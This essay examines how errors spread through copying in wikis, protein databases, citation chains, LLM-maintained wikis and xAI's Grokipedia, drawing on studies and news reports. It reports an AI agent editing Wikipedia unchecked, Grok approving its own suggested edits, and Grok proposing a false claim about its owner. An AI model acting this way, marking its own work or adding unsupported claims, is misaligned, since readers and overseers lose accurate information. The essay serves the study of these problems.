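The founder has an interest in a good result. Other editors were less satisfied and found invented material in OKA's published translations. OKA had also hired people without checking their English. From 22 February 2026, an OKA translator who gets four warnings in six months for text that fails verification can be blocked if another problem is found, according to Mynavi News' *WikipediaでAI翻訳のミス続出、5回でブロックされる新ルールとは* (2026), a Japanese report on the dispute.

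A broader rule followed on 20 March. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes it as prohibiting the use of language models "to generate or rewrite article content", with some exceptions. Editors may ask a model for small corrections to their own prose. They may also use one to translate an article into English, but TechYes' *Wikipedia ai generated article ban* (2026) notes that they must know the original language well enough to confirm that the translation is accurate. Translations therefore still require a competent reader, which the Greenlandic edition lacked. The rule covers only the English edition, so it does not protect the small ones.

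Wikipedia's previous rule banned only new articles that a model wrote from scratch. Adair reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026) that a suspected AI agent called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles and edited others in early March. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the new rule, told him that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" and cause far more disruption than a person.

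Enforcing the rule is harder than undoing vandalism. Patrollers used to catch many hoaxes because the pages were plain blocks of text with no links, but a language model can supply the links, headings and footnotes of a proper article in seconds. It may leave other marks. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, by Wiki Education, which trains new editors, describes bold words and bulleted lists in odd places. But a writer can easily delete those, and according to the new policy, some people naturally write like a language model. An editor who suspects a page therefore has to compare its claims with its sources, and OKA's founder says human verification is still the slowest part of his translators' work.

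## How errors spread and seem to be confirmed

An error that nobody catches can spread from one page to others. Suppose a wiki's page on a town bridge gives its opening date as 1931, when it opened in 1913. The page on the town repeats the date. A page on a local factory says the factory closed in 1925 because the town had no bridge. A reader checking the date then finds 1931 on both the bridge page and the town page, and decides it must be right.

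The town page copies the error, and the factory page uses it to explain the closure. Copies are easier to correct because a search for "1931" will find them. The factory page doesn't give the bridge's date, so someone who corrected the other two pages might not think to check it, and the false explanation would remain.

The reader has mistaken a copy for independent confirmation. Two sources are independent if an error in one doesn't make an error in the other more likely, but the town page is wrong only because the bridge page is. He is now more confident of the date and has less reason to check it elsewhere.

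### A store that copies from itself

A small model shows how copying and correction pull against each other. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

In the model, a store of entries grows at rate g, where g = 1 means new entries arrive each year at a rate equal to the store's current size. A share d of new entries draw on an existing entry chosen at random, and an entry that draws on a false one is also false. Each new entry also has a probability e of being false through the writer's own mistake. People fix false entries at rate c, so if c = 0.5, a false entry lasts two years on average.

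Call the share of false entries in the store f. The chance that the next entry is false is then

e + (1 − e) × d × f.

The first part covers fresh slips. The second covers writers who made no slip but drew on a false entry. The share f stops changing once the false entries that arrive, minus those that people fix, just keep up with the growth of the store:

g × (e + (1 − e) × d × f) − c × f = g × f.

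Solving for f gives the settled share of false entries:

f = g × e / (g × (1 − (1 − e) × d) + c).

With g = 1 and e = 0.02, meaning that writers slip on one new entry in fifty, the settled share depends on the other two numbers like this:

| Share of new entries that draw on old ones (d) | Rate of fixing (c) | Settled share of false entries (f) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 3.2% |
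| 1 | 0 | 100% |

Copying raises the share of false entries from 2 to 17 percent, although the writers are no more careless. Fixing mistakes removes most of that increase. In the last row, every entry draws on an older one and nobody fixes mistakes. The store eventually fills with false entries, even though writers get 98 percent of their work right, because they keep adding errors and any entry based on a false one is also false.

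A store can take a very long time to reach its settled share of errors. If it starts with no errors, nobody fixes any that enter, and d is 0.9, it will be only halfway to 17 percent when it has grown about 350-fold. A low error rate in a young wiki is therefore weak evidence about its later error rate. If c is 0.5, the store is halfway to its much lower settled share by the time it has roughly tripled.

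The model leaves out a lot. Writers don't pick entries at random, so an error in a popular entry will spread further, though more people will also have a chance to notice it. A careful writer may spot a mistake while copying it. Good provenance records might let someone who fixes one entry find all its copies, whereas in the model each copy has to be fixed separately. True entries also go out of date, and some errors matter far more than others. The model also keeps c constant, but if readers take copies for confirmation, as the reader did with the bridge, they may fix fewer errors as the copies multiply.

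### Labels that pass from protein to protein

Gene and protein databases grow in much the same way. Laboratories can read a protein's sequence far faster than they can determine its function by experiment. So a program usually finds a similar sequence whose function is already labelled and copies that label to the new one. The new entry can then supply the label for the next. In 2002, Gilks and others built a probabilistic model of how errors "percolate" through such a database. A later paper by Gilks, Audit and colleagues, *Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases*, applied the model to databases arranged in levels.

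A shared spelling mistake can show that one label was copied from another, which is usually hard to prove. Promponas, Iliopoulos and Ouzounis (2015), in *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction*, found 99 protein entries containing "Putaitve", a misspelling of "putative". Programs had evidently copied it from entry to entry.

That mistake did no harm, but the same researchers found a more serious one. In May 2010, a database published an entry for a fungus that described a pore protein from the cell's nucleus and an enzyme called aconitase as joined into one protein. The researchers found no evidence of the aconitase part. Between November 2012 and April 2014, four more entries appeared with the aconitase label on the ordinary pore protein of other fungi.

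In *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009) measured how common wrong labels are. They checked 7,255 entries labelled as members of 37 enzyme families whose functions were well known from experiments. An entry passed only if its sequence had the right general patterns, contained the parts needed for the reaction, and resembled known members of the family closely enough.

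For most enzyme families, close to 0 percent of the labels were wrong in Swiss-Prot, the part of UniProt that curators review. Average error rates ranged from 5 to 63 percent across six broad groups of enzymes in TrEMBL, the unreviewed part, and in two other databases that rely mostly on automatic labels. For ten of the 37 families, more than 80 percent of the labels were wrong in at least one database.

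The problem had also grown. In one of the automatic databases, almost none of the entries that scientists submitted for these families in 1993 were wrong, compared with about 40 percent of those from 2005. When Schnoes and colleagues went back to a random sample of 111 wrong entries, only three had correct labels, so c in the model was close to zero. Part of the reason may be that original entries in the main databases aren't easy to change, as Promponas and colleagues point out.

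It is less clear how much of the error came from copying. About 85 percent of the mistakes were labels more specific than the evidence supported. A program can make that mistake without copying a false entry, whenever two proteins look alike but do different things. The model can't settle the question either, because if nobody fixes errors, an error rate of 40 percent could come from writers who make mistakes 6 percent of the time and copy heavily (d = 0.9), or from writers who make mistakes 40 percent of the time and never copy. Schnoes and colleagues also chose families that are easy to confuse with close relatives that catalyse different reactions, so error rates for other proteins may be lower.

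The three automatic databases had nearly the same error rates for five of the six groups. This didn't surprise the researchers, because many of the entries were identical. A biologist who looked up a protein in all three would often have found the same label three times, and might have thought it well confirmed.

Human curators help, but they can make the same mistakes when they rely on similarity. In *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations*, Jones, Brown and Baumann (2007) estimated how many errors a curated database of gene functions already had by adding more at known rates and measuring how much worse its predictions became. By their estimate, 49 percent of the labels based on sequence similarity were wrong, compared with 13 to 18 percent of the rest. Even Swiss-Prot had a wrong label for one soybean protein, although a published experiment had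 correctly identified it.

A more recent study suggests that the problem persists. *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation* (2021) reports laboratory tests of 122 proteins from a single class of enzyme. The tests revealed four other activities that didn't match the labels. The paper infers from the sequences that at least 78 percent of the class may be mislabeled, but acknowledges that one class is a narrow basis for a general estimate.

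### How a guess became a fact

Scientists spread claims by citing one another. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced the citations behind one claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce, and are damaged by, beta amyloid, a protein that also builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Greenberg found 242 papers that discussed the claim and 675 citations between them.

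Four papers, all from one laboratory, had data supporting the claim and became its standard sources. Six others had data that weakened or contradicted it. In three of those six, independent laboratories examined 35 patients in all. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and no more than five in any of the others, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Yet the four supportive papers received 94 percent of the 214 citations to the ten papers. Two of the six neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the supportive four, so rivalry between laboratories doesn't explain the imbalance.

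Many authors seem to have learned of the evidence from reviews, which summarise other people's work. Greenberg counted 220,553 chains of citations supporting the claim, and 63 percent of them ran through a single review. The number of chains can easily mislead. If five papers cite a review, and the review cites four experiments, those nine citations make 20 chains, all leading to the same four experiments. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold, while the number of chains grew 777-fold.

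Some claims also changed as authors passed them on. One paper found none of the protein in three of its five patients, and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited it as support, and one said it had "confirmed" the finding. Another paper had suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it when stating as fact that the deposits come first. Scientists then used the claim in grant applications. Greenberg obtained copies of nine successful ones and found distortions like these in eight.

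He didn't test the claim experimentally, so his study shows only that people believed it more firmly than the published evidence justified. He also decided which papers counted as critical, though a colleague checked his reading of all the papers with original data. The scientists who passed over the critical papers may have had good reasons to distrust them, but if so, they didn't publish those reasons, since no paper in the network disputed the critical data.

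Greenberg chose one claim from his own field, so his results don't show how often this happens. Others have since used similar methods in other fields. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traces the citations behind some often-repeated figures on food and water through thousands of documents. It counts how many citation chains end in a document that gives no source or doesn't make the claim.

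### When the source got it from the page

The citation chains in Greenberg's network at least led back to some experiments, but a chain can also lead back to where it started. Suppose someone adds a false middle name to a politician's Wikipedia article without giving a source. A journalist copies the name into a newspaper profile. Another Wikipedia editor notices that the name has no source, finds the profile and cites it in a footnote. The article now seems to satisfy Wikipedia's rule that claims need reliable sources, and a reader who checks the footnote will find the name in the profile.

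The footnote makes the error harder to remove, because an editor who deletes the name will seem to be contradicting a newspaper. But the article's history shows when each claim first appeared. If the name was on Wikipedia before the profile came out, the newspaper may have copied it, and a suspicious editor can ask for an earlier source. A reader who looks only at the current article won't see this evidence. Most wikis also have no control over whether the publications they cite name their sources.

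The same loop can form between databases and journals. Promponas and colleagues cite a 2013 enzyme paper by Percudani and others whose title describes "how errors in biological databases are incorporated in scientific papers and vice versa".

### References to papers that don't exist

Language models can start such a loop by generating a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. A model can predict a plausible title and attach the names of real researchers and a real journal. If an author doesn't look the reference up, it may end up in print.

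The largest estimate of how often papers cite invented references comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They collected 111 million references from three sites where researchers post papers before publication and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles, and searched for each title in large databases. Some real titles are always missing because of misprints or obscure publishers. The missing share was stable until late 2022, so they used it as a baseline and counted only the rise above it. They estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued to the end of the year.

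An audit by Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet* instead tried to identify invented references one by one. It found 4,046 of them in 2,810 biomedical papers, out of about 2.5 million published from January 2023 to February 2026 (Badalova and Mayr, *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, 2026). In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one invented reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026 (Retraction Watch, *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026).

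Both studies found a steep rise, but their totals differ widely. For PubMed Central, Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references in August 2025 alone, about twice as many as the audit found there in more than three years. Much of the gap probably comes from the methods. The audit checked only references with an identifying number, which many invented references may lack. Practical Neurology adds that the audit estimated how many of the references it flagged were actually fake, but not how many fakes it missed. Zhao and colleagues' estimate could be too high, because anything else that made titles harder to find after 2022 would raise it.

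Zhao and colleagues nevertheless consider their figure conservative, partly because they looked only for titles that don't exist. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), which searched papers on computing education, found a reference with a real title and the right conference but entirely the wrong authors. It confirmed 30 invented references in 14 papers and concluded that they are still relatively rare. The 146,932 is the best available guide to scale, but the 4,046 are more certain because the audit identified each reference individually. Neither study shows that a language model invented every one, and some may come from deliberate fraud.

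Most invented references get past the people who check papers. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology papers from first posting online to journal publication, and found that 85.3 percent of the invented references were still there. The fakes were spread across many papers, with a few in each, so an editor can't find most of them by looking for obviously bad papers. Automatic checkers can help, but they raise many false alarms. In Badalova and Mayr's test of five such tools, the one that caught the most found 32 of 33 problem references but also flagged 36 of 71 good ones.

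Once an invented reference is in print, a search can seem to confirm that it is real. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries in Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, for papers that don't exist but that other papers cite. An author who searches for one of these titles to check it will find an entry. The researchers' own method could also miss an invented reference if enough authors had copied it, because it accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed consistent citations to it in several papers.

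A sentence with an invented reference may still be true, since the author may be right about the facts and careless about the footnote. A real reference can also mislead, as with the paper that supposedly confirmed the findings about muscle disease. Zhao and colleagues believe that real papers cited for claims they don't contain are a more common problem than invented ones, and harder to detect, because someone has to read the paper.

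### What twenty agreeing sources are worth

Copying is the extreme case, in which the copy adds no evidence. More often, sources share only some of their errors, for example because they rely on the same census or some of the same books. A formula gives the amount of evidence such sources provide together.

Suppose n sources each estimate the population of a city, and a reader takes the average. Each estimate has the same typical error, with variance s² (the average of the squared errors). If the errors are independent, the variance of the average is s² / n, so it keeps shrinking as the reader adds sources. Now suppose that every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they are always the same. The variance of the average is then

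(s² / n) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ),

because each source shares part of its error with each of the n − 1 others. The reader would do just as well with a smaller number of independent sources, namely

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

If the correlation ρ between the sources' errors is 0.5, twenty sources are worth 20 / 10.5, or about two independent ones. A thousand would still be worth just under two, because averaging removes only the errors that the sources don't share. Adding one source with independent errors to the twenty would bring the total to almost three, provided the reader gave it enough weight. If ρ were 0.1, the original twenty would be worth about seven.

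The formula assumes that every pair of sources is equally correlated. It applies to averages of numbers, so it is only a rough guide for claims that are either true or false. Readers rarely know ρ, but they can still ask where the sources got their information. If nineteen of twenty websites took a population figure from the same report, most of their agreement is due to that report.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

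Someone who asks a second language model to check the first hopes that ρ, the correlation between their errors, is low. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of many models on multiple-choice tests. One dataset covered 71 models and more than 14,000 questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In another dataset, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random.

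These comparisons may exaggerate how unusual the models' agreement is. Test writers try to make some wrong answers tempting, so people who got the same question wrong would probably also agree more often than chance. But two of the models, from Google and a company called Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

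Models from the same company tended to share more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Replacing a weak checker with a rival company's best model may therefore add less independence than expected. The models in the study are now old, but if the pattern has continued, newer models make fewer errors and have a larger fraction of them in common.

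The percentages can't stand in for ρ, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong. In another of the study's tests, which comes closer to measuring ρ, twenty models rated how well job applicants suited various jobs, and the researchers compared their ratings with a person's. The errors of a typical pair of models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. At that level, twenty models would give about as much information as 1.5 independent ones. The true correlation could be lower, because whenever the person's rating was odd, every model seemed to make the same error.

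Kim and colleagues also had one model grade the answers of the others. It accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one, so it overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself. If a wiki's owner uses a second model to check the first one's pages, the remaining errors will tend to be those that both models make, and the owner will trust those pages more because they passed the check.

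### Model collapse

Language models also learn from one another's output. In July 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models got worse when each new one learned from text the previous one had written, an effect called model collapse.

One reason is that rare things get lost. Suppose a word appears in one sentence in a thousand, and each new model learns from a thousand sentences written by the previous one. There is about a 37 percent chance that none of those sentences contains the word. If none does, the next model can't learn it, and neither can any later model that learns only from that model's output. This resembles the last row of the earlier table, where every new entry draws on an old one and errors eventually take over.

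Gerstgrasser and colleagues responded to a 2023 version of Shumailov and colleagues' work with *Is model collapse inevitable?* in April 2024, before the *Nature* paper came out. They kept the original human data and added the models' output to it, rather than replacing the old data at each step. According to *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), they found that the models' error can then stay within a limit. In the example, the rare word would remain in the original sentences, so every new model would have a chance to learn it.

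*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) accepts both that collapse is inevitable if models learn only from other models' output and that a large enough share of real data keeps training stable. So the early fear that AI-written text would ruin all later models now looks exaggerated, at least while developers keep their human data.

Researchers still disagree about what counts as collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists several definitions. Under the strictest, a model has collapsed if learning from synthetic data makes it even slightly worse than learning from real data alone would have. Under another, it has collapsed only if it loses rare cases. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as doing significantly worse than a model that learned from the same amount of natural data. Two researchers can therefore agree about an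 experiment's results but disagree about whether the model collapsed.

An average score can also hide damage. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* found that training on a model's output could strengthen what the model already did well while weakening skills it had barely learned. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) argues that communities with little data of their own are most at risk for a similar reason. This fits the experience of the small-language Wikipedias.

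Keeping the original data protects a model's general abilities, but it doesn't remove false sentences from the new data developers add. A model could learn from millions of sound papers and still pick up an invented reference that several other papers repeat, without getting noticeably worse at anything else. Zhao and colleagues expect future models to learn today's invented references, though they did not test this.

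## Knowledge bases written and maintained by AI agents

A language model can pass on errors without any new training by writing a page that another model, or the same model a week later, relies on. Newton's wiki and others like it work this way. Karpathy published the pattern in April 2026 as a text file for people to paste into their own AI agents. He contrasts it with the usual way of using a language model on a collection of documents, in which software finds a few relevant passages for each question, the model answers from them, and nothing is saved. In an LLM wiki, the model reads each document when it arrives, writes pages from it, and answers later questions from those pages.

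Karpathy compares the wiki to the "Memex", a private store of linked documents that the American engineer Vannevar Bush imagined in 1945. Bush couldn't work out who would maintain it. Karpathy argues that people give up on wikis because the upkeep grows faster than the benefit, whereas a language model doesn't get bored and can update 15 files in one pass. His argument addresses the labour of upkeep but not its accuracy, and an agent can also put the same mistake in all 15 files.

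### How an LLM wiki works

The wiki consists of sources, pages and a rules file. The sources are articles, papers and other documents that the owner has chosen, and the model reads them but never changes them. The model writes the pages, which are summaries, comparisons, and entries on people and ideas. The rules file tells the model how to lay out the pages and what to do in each situation. The owner and the model revise the rules together as they find out what works.

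When the owner adds a source, a typical sequence looks like this:

1. The model reads the source and discusses the main points with the owner.
2. It writes a summary page.
3. It updates the index, which lists every page with a one-line description.
4. It revises the other pages that the source bears on. One source may affect 10 to 15 pages.
5. It adds an entry to a log of everything it has done.

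To answer a question, the model looks through the index, opens the pages that seem relevant and writes an answer with citations. It can file a useful answer in the wiki as a new page. The owner also periodically asks for a "lint", a programmers' word for an automatic search for likely mistakes. The model then looks for pages that contradict each other, claims that newer sources have superseded, pages that no other page links to, and topics that still need a page.

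Karpathy prefers to add one source at a time, read the summaries and check the updates. He also says an owner can add many sources at once with less supervision. Someone who built a wiki to save time will be tempted to do that.

### What happens to one misread sentence

Suppose the owner of a wiki on public transport adds a report containing the sentence "All but three of the city's 40 stations had step-free access by 2019." The model misses the first two words and writes on its summary page that three of the 40 stations had step-free access.

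The model then updates the other pages. It writes on the transport company's page that the company neglected disabled passengers, and ranks the city last of five on the accessibility page. A month later, the owner asks which city has done worst. The model opens the accessibility page, names this city, and files the answer as a new page. Four pages now contain the error or a conclusion based on it, but the model misread the report only when it wrote the summary.

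A lint compares pages with one another, and the four pages agree, so it finds nothing wrong. The next year, a new report says that 38 stations have step-free access. This doesn't contradict a figure of three for 2019, so the model may well record that the city has made a lot of progress. A rule that every sentence must have a citation doesn't help either, because the summary cites a real report that does discuss the stations.

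Anyone who compares the summary with the report will see the mistake in seconds. Reading the summary alone isn't enough, because "three of the 40 stations" is believable to someone who hasn't seen the original sentence. The best time to compare them is just after the model writes the summary, before the error reaches other pages. But the model never alters the sources, so the owner can still compare them years later if something prompts him to.

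In the comments under Karpathy's file, the user lidorshimoni suggests making the model support its claims with exact quotations from the sources. A simple program can confirm that a quotation appears in the source, but not that the claim follows from it. However, a person who sees "All but three" next to "three of the 40" will notice the problem without opening the report.

An LLM wiki doesn't necessarily give more wrong answers than a model that goes back to the sources each time. Suppose the model has a 2 percent chance of misreading a particular sentence in a report each time it reads it, and the wiki's owner asks ten questions that depend on that sentence. If the model rereads the report for every question, the expected number of wrong answers is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2. If it reads the report once and answers from the wiki page it wrote, there is a 2 percent chance that all ten answers are wrong,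 so the expected number is again 0.2.

The owner can more easily notice a wrong answer when the model rereads the report each time, because that answer will usually contradict the other nine. When the answers come from the wiki, all ten agree even if the page is wrong. Once somebody finds the mistake, though, the wiki has an advantage, because the owner can correct the page, while a model that rereads the report may misread it again.

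The model also rewrites pages as new sources come in, and lidorshimoni worries that over many updates the pages will lose nuance and hallucinations will become "ground truth". Suppose each rewrite has a 1 in 200 chance of changing what a particular sentence means. The chance that the sentence keeps its meaning through 100 rewrites is then

0.995<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.61.

The 1 in 200 figure is invented, but a page about a company that is in the news every day could go through 100 rewrites within months. Karpathy recommends storing the wiki in a system that keeps every earlier version. The owner can then recover the original sentence, if he realises it has changed.

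### What users found when their wikis grew

By June 2026, some users had run into a practical difficulty with the lint, because asking a model to compare every pair of pages in a large wiki would be slow and expensive. Newton's 1,440 pages make more than a million pairs. A user called hmbseaotter has the model compare each new source only with the 8 to 15 pages it affects. The model labels any conflict as soft, a mismatch of scope, or hard. A hard conflict stops the wiki from taking in anything else until the owner resolves it and writes down how. An ordinary program enforces this by searching every page for the words "Status: Unresolved", which takes very little computing however big the wiki gets.

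For wider checks, hmbseaotter's model looks at pages that have changed since the last lint and pages one or two links away. This assumes that two pages with no topic or link in common will rarely contradict each other. Hmbseaotter admits that this misses contradictions between old pages that never come up in the same check. An occasional sweep of the whole wiki is meant to catch those, but even a full sweep would miss the mistake about the stations.

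Another user, distorx, has about 7,500 notes describing a network of some 30 computers. Programs write many of these notes directly from the computers' settings and other records, so part of this wiki is more like Lsjbot's encyclopedia than Karpathy's wiki. A wrong note about a computer is likely to cause a visible problem when someone acts on it.

Distorx reports that a keyword search takes about 0.07 seconds, and that one run reduced the share of notes with no incoming links from about 31 percent to about 19 percent. The run did this by writing hub pages that link to the notes, which would have improved the figure just as much if the notes had been false. Neither user gives an error rate. Programs can time searches and count links and conflicts, but to count false sentences, somebody would have to compare the pages with their sources.

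### The case for a public encyclopedia run by agents

Karpathy was thinking of individuals and teams, but his argument about upkeep applies at least as well to a public encyclopedia. Wikipedia's smaller editions have too few competent editors to correct the pages they already have. Agents could in principle compare millions of articles every week with whatever had been published since, which no group of volunteers could do.

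Agents might also find material that people miss. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) draws this lesson from two articles about himself. He teaches journalism and created the fact-checking site PolitiFact. He found no errors in Wikipedia's article about him, but he thinks it dwells on trivial events, neglects bigger ones and contains no criticism of his work. He says AI is good at finding details in obscure parts of the internet and could supply context that overworked editors don't have time to look for.

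Jimmy Wales, the founder of Wikipedia, says that AI hallucinations get worse "the more obscure the topic" (Sen and Strumpf, 2026, *Wikipedia founder Jimmy Wales sees no threat from Musk's Grokipedia*). Obscure articles are also where AI's help would be most valuable, because popular ones already have plenty of editors. Wales has an interest in the success of human editors, but it is plausible that a model does worse on subjects about which it has seen little text.

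An agent that searches for sources before it writes should do better than a model that relies on what it learned in training, but how much better depends on what sources exist. For a minor politician or a small village, the agent may find only a few pages, and some of them may be about a different person or place with the same name.

A public encyclopedia also lacks some safeguards of a private wiki. Karpathy chooses the sources for his wiki, so he has some idea of what the pages should say. Readers of a public encyclopedia didn't choose its sources and mostly come to it because they don't know the subject.

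### Grokipedia's articles and where they came from

The best-known attempt at such an encyclopedia is Grokipedia. Elon Musk's company xAI launched it on 27 October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia, which Musk considers too liberal. xAI's language model, Grok, writes the articles and decides on changes to them. Readers can't edit articles, but can suggest corrections through a form. The site started with roughly 885,000 articles and had more than 6 million by August 2026, according to *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026).

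Grokipedia began largely as a copy of Wikipedia. Harrison, in *Nine Based Takes on Grokipedia*, cites a Cornell Tech study in which 56 percent of the entries carried a notice that they were "adapted from Wikipedia". Harrison calls these entries wholesale copies, although the notice shows only that they started from Wikipedia's text. Either way, finding the same claim on both sites is often not independent confirmation. The 56 percent figure dates from soon after Grokipedia's launch. Most of its present articles were added later, and the share of copies among them could be quite different.

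*What did Elon change?* (2025) compared a full download of Grokipedia's text with English Wikipedia. It found that Grokipedia cited Stormfront, a Nazi website, 42 times and InfoWars, a conspiracy website, 34 times, while English Wikipedia cited neither. The study describes these numbers as trivial next to the total.

An article can cite a bad source without relying on its claims. Indicator, a publication about online deception, describes one of the InfoWars citations, in the entry on the "Clinton body count", a false theory that blames Bill and Hillary Clinton for a series of deaths. The entry cites InfoWars as an example of a site that has promoted the theory, which is a reasonable use of the source. Someone would have to read the 76 citations in context to know how many support false claims.

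A slant can be harder to see than a bad source. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Posztos, 2026) compared the two encyclopedias' biographies of 1,614 Democratic and Republican politicians in February and November 2026. For nine in ten Republicans, but only about half of the Democrats, Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it.

Posztos found a different pattern from the favouritism towards Republicans that this suggests. In both encyclopedias, the more conservative a politician's voting record in Congress, the more conservative the biography's author seemed. The effect was about twice as strong in Grokipedia, so its biographies of the most liberal politicians leaned further left than Wikipedia's, and those of the most conservative leaned further right. Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent money got no extra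 help, which is some evidence against the simplest suspicion, that the site promotes the candidates its owner supports.

Posztos measured how far Grokipedia differs from Wikipedia, not how far it differs from the truth, and Wikipedia might make politicians sound more alike than they are. But finding the pattern took a comparison of more than a thousand pages. Nobody could have found it by reading one biography carefully, because every sentence in that biography might be accurate.

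### An editor that reviews its own work

Grok wrote the articles and has also written many of the suggested corrections to them. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports an analysis by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, which found that Grok's suggestions increased sharply in December 2025 and came to make up more than three-quarters of the total. Grok also decided which suggestions to accept, and it approved about two-thirds of its own and 70 percent of those from people.

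Grok rejected a third of its own suggestions, so its review was more than a formality. In one case, it suggested adding to the article on the politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that she had refused an interview with a Fox News host. It then rejected the suggestion because it considered the refusal a minor personal conflict that would distract from more notable events, and many human editors would have agreed.

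But that was a decision about importance, and a model can make such decisions sensibly while missing factual errors. If Grok misreads a source when writing a suggestion, it may well make the same mistake when reviewing it, just as models in Kim and colleagues' study accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves. The approval rates can't show whether this happens, because a reviewer that rejects a third of all suggestions might be rejecting the worst third or a random third.

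Grok's suggestions could be wrong. On 31 January 2026, it proposed adding to Musk's article the false claim that he had never been mentioned in the government's files on Jeffrey Epstein. A batch released the day before mentioned him several times, though a mention isn't evidence of wrongdoing.

### The halt that readers couldn't see

In the summer of 2026, DiResta and Robertson noticed that some suggested changes to Grokipedia had been waiting for a decision for more than six weeks. In the site's first months, the median wait had been about three minutes. They wondered at first whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, so they submitted an uncontroversial correction to the article on Musk's company SpaceX. The article didn't properly cover the company's sale of shares to the public on 12 June. Other people had already suggested the same update, some of them the day after the sale, and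 were still waiting.

The two researchers also looked for signs of activity elsewhere. Grokipedia doesn't publish a list of its most popular articles, but its search box shows the most viewed titles that contain a given word. They entered the 10,000 most common words in the site's titles and got more than 300,000 pages. Of the pages they examined, 34,519 had at least one suggested edit, and none showed a decision from the previous three months. On the article about ChatGPT, for example, Grok had approved 12 suggestions on 24 April, the day they arrived, and had made no decisions since.

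Grok could still have been changing the articles without recording it. To test this, they used the Wayback Machine, which saves copies of web pages. They found about 480 Grokipedia articles with saved copies from both before and after 24 April, and the body text was the same in all of them. These articles aren't a random sample, since popular pages probably get saved more often. But an active encyclopedia would be most likely to update its popular pages, so the result is good evidence that updates had stopped across the whole site.

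Grok's own suggestions stopped in stages between March and mid-April, before its decisions did. People went on submitting about 216 suggestions a week, and 13,002 were waiting by the time of the study. At that rate, only about 3,000 can have arrived after Grok stopped making decisions, so most of the backlog was already there, unless the two figures cover different pages. DiResta and Robertson don't think spam had overwhelmed the system. They point out that 97 percent of submissions were factual corrections, and that Grok had been accepting about three-quarters of these.

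Lawfare published their findings on 5 August, 103 days after the last decision. Some contributors had complained on Reddit and X within weeks of the stoppage, although the headline at Techdirt, a technology site, was "Basically No One Noticed". In mid-June one contributor wrote that reviews had been stuck for more than 50 days. He said that someone at xAI had acknowledged the complaint but couldn't tell him when reviews would resume. According to Adair, updates restarted in late September, about five months after they stopped.

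The contributors noticed because they were waiting for an answer, but ordinary readers had no such clue. The pages loaded as usual, and an unmaintained article looks the same as one that needs no changes. For those five months Grokipedia was much like the copy of Wikipedia in a drawer, except that it still had a form for corrections. If Wikipedia's editors fixed an error in May, any copy of that error on Grokipedia would have remained until at least September.

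It is hard to say how many readers this affected. DiResta and Robertson cite an estimate of 6.7 million visits to the site in June. They also report that the site's own counter shows more than 83 million views of the article on Barack Obama since the launch. At the June rate, the entire site would have had only about 60 million visits in nine months. Unless traffic was much higher earlier, many of the counted views probably came from programs.

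### An edit log that changed afterwards

The halt was easier to establish because Grokipedia lists the suggestions for each article and what happened to them. This log is also outsiders' main way to learn how Grok makes decisions, but it proved unreliable.

On 14 March, Grok seems to have rewritten articles across the whole site. Each suggested edit is tied to a passage, and many of those passages were reworded or removed in the rewrite. Suggestions that Grok had accepted months earlier then appeared in the log as rejected, with the message "Highlighted section not found". DiResta and Robertson compared the log with the Tow Center's archive, which listed ten early edits to the article on the actress Prunella Scales as approved. Nine of them now appeared in the log as rejected, although the article still seemed to include them.

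The cause was probably a technical fault rather than an attempt to mislead. But anyone relying on the current log would get Grok's acceptance rate wrong, and a contributor might think Grok had turned down a correction it had made. The Tow Center's archive exposed the problem because it was a separate copy that later changes to the site couldn't alter. The Tow Center had built it from a public feed of edits, and by early March that feed had stopped working too.

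### Thirty-two errors in one article

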